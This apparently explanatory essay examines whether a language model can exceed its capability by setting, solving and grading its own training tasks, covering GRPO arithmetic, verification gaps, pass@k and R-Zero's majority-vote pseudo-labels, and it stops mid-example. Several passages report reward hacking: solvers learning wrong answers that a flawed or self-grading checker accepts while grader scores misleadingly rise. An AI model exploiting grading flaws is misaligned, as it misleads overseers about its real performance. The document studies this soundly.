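# Can a model exceed its current capability by training on tasks it sets and grades itself?

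## The training loop and the claimed limit on it

A large language model is a program that produces text, including code and worked mathematics. Billions of numerical weights determine what it produces. Developers first set those weights by training the model to predict text that people wrote. They then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People have usually supplied both the tasks and the means of scoring. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the scale and complexity of what models now produce. One way around this shortage is to have the model write the tasks and score the attempts itself.

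Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve by training on tasks it sets and grades itself. If it trains only on work it can grade, it may just reinforce skills it already has.

### Once round the loop

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides self-play into three roles, all of which one model can play. The proposer writes tasks. The solver attempts them, and training changes how it does so. The grader, which can be a model, a program, a proof checker, a vote or a person, scores each attempt. After grading, a rule called a filter determines which tasks and answers enter training. The loop is closed when the model being trained produces all the tasks, answers and grades.

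Suppose the proposer asks for a program that takes a list of intervals on a line and returns the total length they cover, counting overlaps once. It attaches some tests, one of which checks that the intervals 1–4 and 3–6 cover a length of 5. The solver writes eight programs, and the grader runs each against the tests. Three pass, while most of the others add the lengths together and return 6. The filter keeps the task because some attempts passed and some failed. The training algorithm then makes the solver more likely to write programs like the three that passed and less likely to write programs like the five that failed. The solver's pass rate on a task is the share of its attempts that the grader accepts, here three in eight.

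After enough updates, the solver gets intervals right nearly every time, and the proposer has to set harder tasks, though nothing guarantees that it will. The roles may share one set of weights, but Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether training the solver reliably makes the same model a better proposer or grader.

The loop combines older ideas. In 2017 Sukhbaatar and colleagues published asymmetric self-play, in which one agent acted under two control policies named Alice and Bob. Alice did something in a simulated environment, and Bob then had to undo it or repeat it. Alice's reward grew with the extra time Bob took, which favoured tasks that were quick to set and that Bob had not yet mastered. Every task was possible, because Alice had just done it.

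Two methods from 2022 brought the idea closer to language models. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. People still supplied the questions. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model, write tens of thousands more, together with the answers. They discarded new tasks that were worded too much like existing ones, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Combining self-written tasks with graded attempts gives roughly the loop described above, which a number of systems from 2025 onwards run using reinforcement learning.

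### Four things a filter can check

Filtering covers four separate checks, and a task can pass three of them and fail the fourth.

According to Yang and colleagues, a model can learn from a generated task only if something can evaluate the outcome. Running tests will grade a sorting program, but there is no comparable way to grade a eulogy, although another model can offer an opinion of it.

A task can be gradable and still badly posed. For example, no whole number has a square of 2, so if the task is to find one, a one-line program will correctly reject every attempt, and the solver has no answer to learn. A task can also have more correct answers than the grader accepts. If the task is to find "the" number whose square is 9 and the stored answer is 3, the program will wrongly reject −3, and the solver will learn to avoid a correct answer.

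The tasks a model sets itself may also lack novelty. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 system, by Zhao and colleagues, whose proposer tended to produce trivial problems of the form f(x) = x, where the output repeats the input. Such a problem has a definite answer and a program can grade it perfectly, but it is not worth setting again.

Difficulty depends on both the task and the solver, so it changes as the solver trains. Pass rate is the usual measure, but it is imprecise. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard, that it has no answer, or that the tests contain a bug. A pass rate of one half may mean that the task is at the edge of the solver's ability, or that its wording has two readings and the solver picks each half the time. Yang and colleagues also want generated tasks to be relevant, which pass rates don't measure.

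### Why a group of identical scores teaches nothing

The reason for caring about intermediate pass rates lies in the arithmetic of the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It takes a group of G attempts at one task, with scores r₁ to r_G, and gives each attempt an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

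An attempt's advantage is its score, r_i, minus the group's average, r̄, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, s. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Rarer successes count for more, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65.

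If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every numerator is zero and the scores don't change the weights. (The spread is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, which can still change the weights, but that penalty doesn't depend on whether the attempts were right.

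A task therefore teaches the solver something only when its group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Pass rate p | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
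| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a pass rate of 0.99 is as likely to be wasted as one with a pass rate of 0.01. Some systems therefore reward the proposer for tasks that the solver passes about half the time, but Liu and colleagues report that training on several such rewards at once is often unstable.

Larger groups of answers are more likely to include a rare success, but they require more computation. They don't help when a task's pass rate is exactly zero. A better grader doesn't remove this limit, because if all eight answers in a group are wrong, even a perfect grader can only mark them all wrong. The first success has to come from luck, from training on an easier task first, or from outside the loop.

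### The argument for a limit

Many of these loops do stall. Liu and colleagues describe systems that peak early and then decline, and others that depend on carefully tuned prompts to keep the proposer's tasks reasonable. Some do better when their developers periodically bring in data with known answers to put the grader right. A short argument would explain why a loop should run out of things to teach:

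1. A task enters training only if a present model can grade attempts at it.
2. What a present model can grade, it can largely already do.
3. So training repeats what the model can already do.

The first premise is true by definition in a closed loop. It is false as worded when a program or a person does the grading, as in the training environments that people build by hand. It still partly holds if the model has to write the grading program, because the model must know enough about the task to write a sound test.

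The second premise is the disputed one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the standard counterexample, Sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. The essay also cites a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which someone can test quickly. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that, when creating training data for many tasks, writing a program that checks answers is easier than writing out the solutions. On that basis, they built a system that generates puzzles along with their checkers.

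Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Liu and colleagues cite one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A proposer can pick a number, apply the function, publish the result and ask for the original number. The proposer doesn't need to be able to reverse the function, and neither does the grader, who just applies the function to the solver's answer and compares the output with the published result. So the second premise cannot be true of every task.

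This weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to, because a solver facing a one-way function has a pass rate of practically zero. Its groups of attempts never mix passes and failures, so the task gives it no useful training signal. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a gap that exceeds the solver's capacity stalls learning. The loop needs tasks on which grading is somewhat ahead of solving, and more of them as the solver catches up.

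The gap between solving a problem and checking the solution also isn't always there. Sudoku and reversed functions belong to NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Many tasks fall outside this class. To confirm that a chess move is the best one available, a player has to search through much the same lines of play as someone looking for the move. Liu and colleagues put the gap in grammar correction close to zero, and suggest that in healthcare judging may be harder than doing. That is plausible, since anyone can write a treatment plan, but it may take months to find out whether it was a good one. The second premise looks about right for tasks like these.

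The stalled systems are consistent with the argument, but they are weak evidence for it over other explanations. A proposer that keeps returning to f(x) = x is failing to produce new, difficult tasks, even though there are still tasks it can grade. A better filter or a better reward for the proposer might fix this without changing the grader.

The argument also refers to the model's present capability, so it describes only one turn of the loop. If that turn makes the model slightly better at solving tasks and, through the shared weights, slightly better at grading them, the model can grade more tasks in the next turn and the limit rises. Experiments are needed to determine whether it rises far enough to matter.

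### Three meanings of "current capability"

What "can already do" means makes a large difference to whether the conclusion is true, or interesting.

"Current capability" may mean what the model does in a single attempt. On this reading the conclusion is false, because a solver that goes from a 50% pass rate to 95% on some family of problems has exceeded its earlier capability. The algorithm above is designed to produce such gains, which are useful because users mostly see single attempts.

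Capability may mean what the model can do given many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a pass rate of 0.01 has a pass@100 of about 63%, so in this sense it can do a task that it fails on nearly every attempt. Reinforcement learning works directly on attempts the model already makes occasionally, and much of its benefit could come from making occasional successes routine. In *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov considered what would follow if a paper comparing models before and after such training were right. Vladimir_Nesov guessed that 50 attempts by OpenAI's trained model o3 might do as well as about 100 by the model it started from, while 10,000 attempts by the earlier o1 might do only as well as about 400 by its own starting model. These are rough estimates within a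 hypothetical, but they show how one training run can raise capability measured over a few attempts and lower it measured over very many.

The third meaning includes what the model can do with tools and extra computation, such as running code, looking things up, reasoning at greater length or comparing many drafts. Liu and colleagues count the computation available when answering as part of a model's capacity, along with its number of weights. A grader can be the same model as the solver and still get more answers right if it has more computation available. R-Zero, for instance, treats the solver's most frequent answer over many attempts as the correct one. Under this meaning, the second premise may be true, because the model could already do the task with its tools, but the training may still be worthwhile, because afterwards the model can do the task without them.

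The substantive question is therefore whether a loop can bring the solver to pass tasks that it would previously have failed in any feasible number of attempts. The solver can't learn directly from tasks it never passes, but practice on tasks it sometimes passes could raise its pass rate on those too. The numbered argument depends on the unstated assumption that practice does not transfer in this way.

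### Posing a puzzle without being able to solve it

faul_sname (2023), in *faul_sname's Shortform*, a running page of short posts on LessWrong, compared a common view of AI progress to a chess player who plans to master the single skill of "getting better at learning chess", and then to spend an hour on actual chess and become a grandmaster. The target was the assumption that machine-learning research is one general skill on which AI systems will concentrate. The exchange that followed soon turned to whether a model could build its own training tasks in a field it did not know.

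A sceptical reply held that setting up good training tasks requires understanding the field, unless the field has a simple and faithful measure of success. The writer said a major crux was whether anyone could build a curriculum (a sequence of tasks in which each prepares the solver for harder ones) in a subject where neither the person nor the AI had much experience.

The answer drew an analogy with reading a textbook. A reader notices confusions well before being able to resolve them, and each confusion could become a training task. Working on it helps the reader understand more and so notice the next confusion. On this view, posing a puzzle takes some grasp of the context but less expertise than solving it, and that difference could let the model keep improving, perhaps indefinitely. The response was "Seems plausible", with the reservation that the process would take a lot of computation,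 and that the first model to learn a skill this way would need far more than later ones.

The intuition is a good one about proposers, since most people who have studied anything have asked a sensible question with no idea of the answer. But it is an incomplete reply to the numbered argument, because the second premise concerns graders. A schoolchild can ask whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and be unable to tell a sound proof from a bad one. The textbook reader also has worked answers, later chapters and a teacher, which a closed loop lacks. To extend the intuition to graders, the commenter invoked the generation-verification gap, the improvement in a model's outputs when a grader's scores select among them, and so assumed that the learner would know a right answer on seeing it.

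That assumption is safe in some fields. In another comment on the same page, faul_sname expected training on automatically checkable tasks to make models disproportionately good at tasks where a weaker model would struggle to produce an acceptable answer but a weaker grader could easily check one. If so, such a loop would improve a model far beyond its starting point in some subjects and hardly at all in others.

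## What a model gains from training on answers it has graded

A model can learn from its own graded answers only if the grades separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the generation-verification gap. In published measurements, the gap is wide for large models on school mathematics, close to zero on trivia, and absent on Sudoku for all but the largest models tested.

### Measuring the gap

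Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the gap, the gain from selecting answers by their grades, into a formula. Let J(f) be the average true score of answers from a solver f, which is just the share that are right if each answer scores 1 or 0. A grader g also scores every answer, and a rule w turns its scores into weights. The simplest rule is a filter that gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. If f[w(û_g)] stands for the reweighted answers, then

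$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

The 2025 conference version of *Mind the Gap* includes an example about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model gives five answers, three of which are right, so its accuracy, J(f), is 60%. The grader accepts two right answers and one wrong one. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 66.7%, and the gap between the two accuracies is 6.7 percentage points.

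A solver that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its grader. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question x by the gain still available:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

Here J_x is the average score on question x and U_max is the best possible score.

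They measured both quantities in several families of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Each model gave 128 answers to each question and then graded them. On mathematics, when the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used for pretraining. Small models such as Llama-2 7B, which has seven billion weights, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, although they answered some questions correctly.

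Song and colleagues also had models grade one another. These are gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Solver | Graded by the 0.5B model | Graded by the 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| 72B | −4.1 | 2.4 |

As a model that grades its own answers gets larger, it gets better at catching mistakes, but its mistakes also get harder to catch.

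On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the 72B model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

The Sudoku result is more surprising, because a grid is much easier to check than to fill in. On four-by-four grids, the gap was within a tenth of a point of zero for the three smaller Qwen-2 models, but 17 points for the 72B model, on top of a starting accuracy of 9%. A closed loop depends on how hard checking is for the model that does it. Unlike a program, a language model has to reason through the rows, columns and boxes, and the smaller models could not do this reliably.

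### Three times the odds each round

Suppose a solver gets 40% of its answers right, and its grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts 360 of the 400 right ones and 180 of the 600 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver trains on the accepted answers until it gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions, it will be right 67% of the time.

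Filtering multiplies the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. Here that ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

| Rounds of training | Odds of a right answer | Share right | Gain from the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 40% | 27 points |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 19 points |
| 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 9 points |
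| 3 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 3 points |

So a grader that lets through nearly a third of all mistakes can still take a solver from 40% to 95% in three rounds.

This calculation assumes that the retrained solver reproduces the filtered answers exactly. Song and colleagues allow for some loss in retraining and note that it is often small. The calculation also assumes, much less safely, that the grader's errors don't depend on which answer it is grading and that its error rates never change.

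*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a model that graded without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak solver but only 17% of those from a strong one. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both solvers, keeping only the accepted answers would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 2.8 for the weak solver and by less than 1.1 for the strong one.

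Reinforcement learning uses scores to adjust the solver directly, without a filtered dataset, but the two acceptance rates still matter. Gupta and Joshi show that random grading errors multiply the learning signal by the difference between the rates, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This is exact if the algorithm subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives no useful signal, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones makes the solver worse.

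### Answers that never appear and mistakes that always pass

Filtering multiplies the solver's chance of answering a question correctly, so it can't help when that chance is zero. When a right answer is rare and doesn't turn up in a batch of attempts, the solver trains only on other answers, which can make the right one even rarer.

An error that the grader always accepts does a different kind of damage. Suppose 5% of the same solver's answers share one such error, and the grader still accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of other wrong ones. Accuracy climbs from 40% to 63%, 77%, 82% and 83% over four rounds. It then falls, because the grader accepts every answer with the shared error but only 90% of right answers. After 20 rounds, just over half of the solver's answers contain the error. The share of answers that the grader accepts rises the whole time, so anyone watching only the grader's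 scores would think the solver was steadily improving.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a more extreme version of this flaw. Researchers altered an arithmetic checker so that it wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The solver finished with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the solver did not learn to exploit it.

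Real loops do level off quickly. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, on answers the models had graded themselves, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The odds table partly explains this, since fewer mistakes are left to remove after each round. But the models also became less likely to find a right answer when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models were failing to recognise rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones.

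Some of the improvement came from learning to write the final answer in the format the test required, not from grading. This is why the 7B and 14B models did better than their filtered answers after one round.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that a model can improve without outside feedback because it already contains good answers that are hard to get out of it. They suggest that self-training makes those answers easier to produce, which they call sharpening, but they accept that it cannot add information the model lacks.

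A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and taking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. After B, it always ends the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Taking the most likely token at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer. Finding that answer can require searching an enormous number of sequences, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

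A model can therefore grade its own answers by how probable it finds them. Huang and colleagues write this score as

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x. Training then moves probability towards the highest-scoring answer. Once that answer has more than half the probability, choosing step by step is certain to find it.

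Researchers tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. They also trained on the selected answers for some of these models and tasks, which improved performance too.

The theory puts a price on this. If y\*(x) is the likeliest answer to question x, the coverage coefficient is

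$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

An answer the model gives once in 20 attempts contributes 20 to this average, and one it gives once in a million attempts contributes a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up its probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C_cov. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid this requirement, but only under further assumptions about the kind of model being trained.

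Sharpening improves accuracy only where probable answers tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues found that one model assigned noticeably higher probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones on mathematics problems. If most of the training text on a question repeats a misconception, sharpening would make the model repeat it more consistently.

### How far the gap can carry a solver

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer and U_v its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several. Lower is better for both, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. The gap drives both quantities down:

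$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the grader improve, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement. Sun, Liang and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the grader. The gap then decays exponentially to b/k, and the solver's total improvement is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

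where G₀ is the gap at the start.

A model that gets better at grading as it gets better at solving can raise its own limit. In these equations the limit stays finite, because they assume the grader improves more slowly than the solver. If the grader never improves (β = 0), the solver can gain only the usable part of the starting gap. If the grader improves half as fast as the solver, the solver can gain twice that amount, and if the grader improves nine-tenths as fast, the solver can gain ten times that amount.

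To test the equations, Sun, Liang and colleagues trained small models on their own selected answers for ten passes through the data. Exponential curves closely fitted the changes in uncertainty. During this training, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. These scores are for questions in the training set, so they don't measure improvement on new ones. The close fit only modestly supports the theory, because many processes that slow down near a limit look exponential. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of ability when a model is confidently wrong.

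### A model that sets, sits and marks an integration exam

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, first tried self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, one way to make 19 is (7 × 3) − 2. Qwen 2.5 7B solved the puzzles and graded its own solutions, using one of four sets of instructions. Under three of them, the solver found wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the solver's scores diverged from its real performance. Under the most explicit instructions, self-grading worked about as well as grading by a program, and both improved on the starting model by about 20%.

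Simonds and colleagues then had the same model write practice problems, solve them and grade the solutions, with no outside check during training. The practice set contained 9,000 variants of problems from the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. The trained model scored 43% on the exam, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the starting model. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 42%.

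The comparison with GPT-4o means little, because the exam has only 20 problems and one percentage point is a fifth of a problem. The improvement over the starting model is better evidence. Simonds and colleagues checked the final answers by hand, so that correct mathematics in the wrong format would still count. But the practice problems closely resembled the exam, so the result is weak evidence of better integration in general. The scores also levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues think was probably because a frozen copy of the original model did all the grading.

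### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

Self-grading may help with facts a model is still learning, because the model can temporarily recognize them better than it can recall them, although Song and colleagues' trivia result suggests that self-grading is useless for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell a true statement of the fact from a false one. The models consistently recognized the facts before they could recall them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models also lost recall faster than recognition.

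The gap therefore exists for facts that appear in the training data often enough for a model to recognise them but not often enough for it to recall them. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which vary widely in how much coverage they get on the web. A trivia benchmark that mixes well-known facts with ones that barely appear in the training data could easily show almost no gap on average.

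Even inside this window, a model in a closed loop has to come up with the candidate answer itself, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied it in the recognition tests. A model may well guess Paris when asked for the capital of France, but it is unlikely to guess an invented word like Hoibalbali.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. Such a model would grade answers about changing facts poorly because it would pass outdated ones.

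### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Everything so far fits the idea that training on graded answers makes a model's occasional successes routine. To find out whether it does anything more, researchers compare models over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.01 and k = 256, this comes to 92%.

Training can increase the number of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the number it solves in many. A model with a 1% pass rate on each of 100 problems should solve about one of them with a single attempt at each, and about 92 with 256 attempts at each. If training raises the pass rate to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half, the model should then solve about 45 with one attempt and 50 with 256.

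In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are scores from a fixed procedure such as an answer key or a set of tests. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about nine percentage points more problems before training than after. On a benchmark of hard competition problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the original model could not.

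With hundreds of attempts at a problem, a model could reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The original model gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because an answer has to pass every test.

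These experiments used better graders than most closed loops have, so bad grading can't be the main reason the trained models failed to solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across five models, with ordinary reinforcement learning lowering average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025), models trained repeatedly on their own correct answers became more accurate on a single attempt, but their solutions became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

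However, a high pass@256 helps a user only if something can pick out a correct answer from the 256. Without a good grader, the model that solves 45 problems at the first attempt is far more useful than the one whose 25,600 answers include correct ones for 92 problems.

### Tasks with a pass rate of zero

The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues use tasks that a model fails on every attempt. An early reply was ProRL, a 2025 method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on some puzzles where the original model did poorly.

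Sun, Cao and colleagues wanted a test that a model could not pass from memory. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots, and rewrote it as a programming task in an invented language. A 4B Qwen model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because every attempt scored zero.

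The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that each program passed. This got training started, but it stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. At that point they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the held-out problems in the family.

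This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model reliable at tasks it already completes occasionally. Zero successes can't prove that the ability was completely absent, because no finite number of failures can. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 held-out problems, all 12,800 failed, which suggests an average pass rate below about 0.03%. A model with a pass rate of 0.02% would still have an 86% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. Even so, going from less than 0.03% to 100% is a bigger change than the ones Yue and colleagues observed.

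In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of them, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

The two sets of results are compatible. Yue and colleagues studied the usual methods, which reward only complete success, and Sun, Cao and colleagues showed that those methods fail on Manufactoria too. They overcame that failure by using a score that was higher for nearly correct programs than for hopeless ones. The score came from test cases, not from the model's own judgement, so the experiment doesn't show that a closed loop could do the same. A curriculum of easier tasks is another way to get the first success. Cai and colleagues instead gave models a few worked solutions from an outside teacher before reinforcement learning, and the trained models' average pass@256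 was 9.8 points higher than that of the original models. All of these studies used models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

### Gains that need no correct grades

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the grader. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Similar rewards often did not improve Llama or OLMo, a family of models from the research institute Ai2.

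Researchers have proposed several explanations for why random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code, which is associated with correct answers and became more common during training even under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the main effect of random rewards to a change in how varied the model's answers are, and notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training triggers recall of memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the effect depends on the starting model and the input, even when two models train on the same answers with the same random rewards. Different explanations may be right for different models, but in all of them the improvement comes from something already in the model.

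Memorisation is a particular worry with public benchmarks, because the questions may be in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 questions from only the first part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards still helped, but random and inverted rewards no longer did.

A self-grading experiment therefore needs two comparisons, one with the untrained model and one with a model trained on random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the correct grades account for about 8 of the 29 points gained. The test questions should be new, and the result should hold in more than one family of models.

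Reporting the best-scoring version of a model can also inflate a result. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, whose scores vary partly by chance. Wu and colleagues highlight the best of up to five rounds for each model and method. On a programming benchmark with 500 test problems, the highlighted gains range from 0.4 to 4.6 points. If five checkpoints were equally good, with true accuracy near 40% and independent errors, the best would beat the average by about 2.5 points by chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because every checkpoint answers the same questions, but it could still account for several of the smaller gains. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

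## When agreement among the model's own answers is the grade

A model that writes its own questions has no answer key. A common substitute is a vote, in which the model answers each question many times and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Researchers call this answer a pseudo-label because nothing has checked it. Voting often works because correct attempts all reach the same answer while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers, but it fails when too many attempts reach the same wrong answer.

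### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such votes in a training loop. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn with GRPO.

The proposer trains first, while the solver's weights stay fixed. It writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

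$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree and 0 when all ten do.

With this reward alone, the proposer could write the same good problem over and over. R-Zero therefore groups each batch of questions by wording, using BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. It then subtracts a repetition penalty equal to the group's share of the batch, so each question in a group that makes up a fifth of the batch loses 0.2 from its reward.

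Next, the proposer writes 8,000 questions with its weights fixed. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the filter keeps a question if between three and seven answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on these questions, and each attempt scores 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

These steps use agreement in place of the pass rate, without checking whether any answer is right. Agreement equals the pass rate only when the most common answer is correct.

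The method still produced gains. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1, and the 8B version's rose from 49.2 to 54.7. The score of OctoThinker-3B, which is derived from Llama, rose from 26.6 to 29.3. The 4B model also improved on general reasoning tests, from 26.3 to 31.2, although the method trained it only on mathematics.

Training the proposer accounts for only part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer, the 4B model scored 45.0 and the 8B model scored 52.1. The 8B model achieved more than half of its total gain this way.

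Meanwhile, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. As the proposer found harder questions, the solver's votes became less reliable. Unlike a set of tests, which gives a program the same verdict in every round, the vote changes as the solver changes.

### When the most common answer is wrong

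Suppose the proposer writes a question about a cyclist who rides to town at 20 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. The solver must find the average speed for the whole trip, which is 24 km/h because the slower leg takes longer. A tempting mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 25. Suppose the solver answers 24 in 40% of attempts and 25 in 45%, with the other 15% spread across different answers.

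Over many attempts, 25 is the most common answer and becomes the pseudo-label. Agreement is 45%, so the proposer receives a reward of 0.9 and the filter keeps the question. With GRPO, each attempt that gives 25 then has an advantage of about +1.11, and every other attempt, including any that gives the correct answer, has about −0.90.

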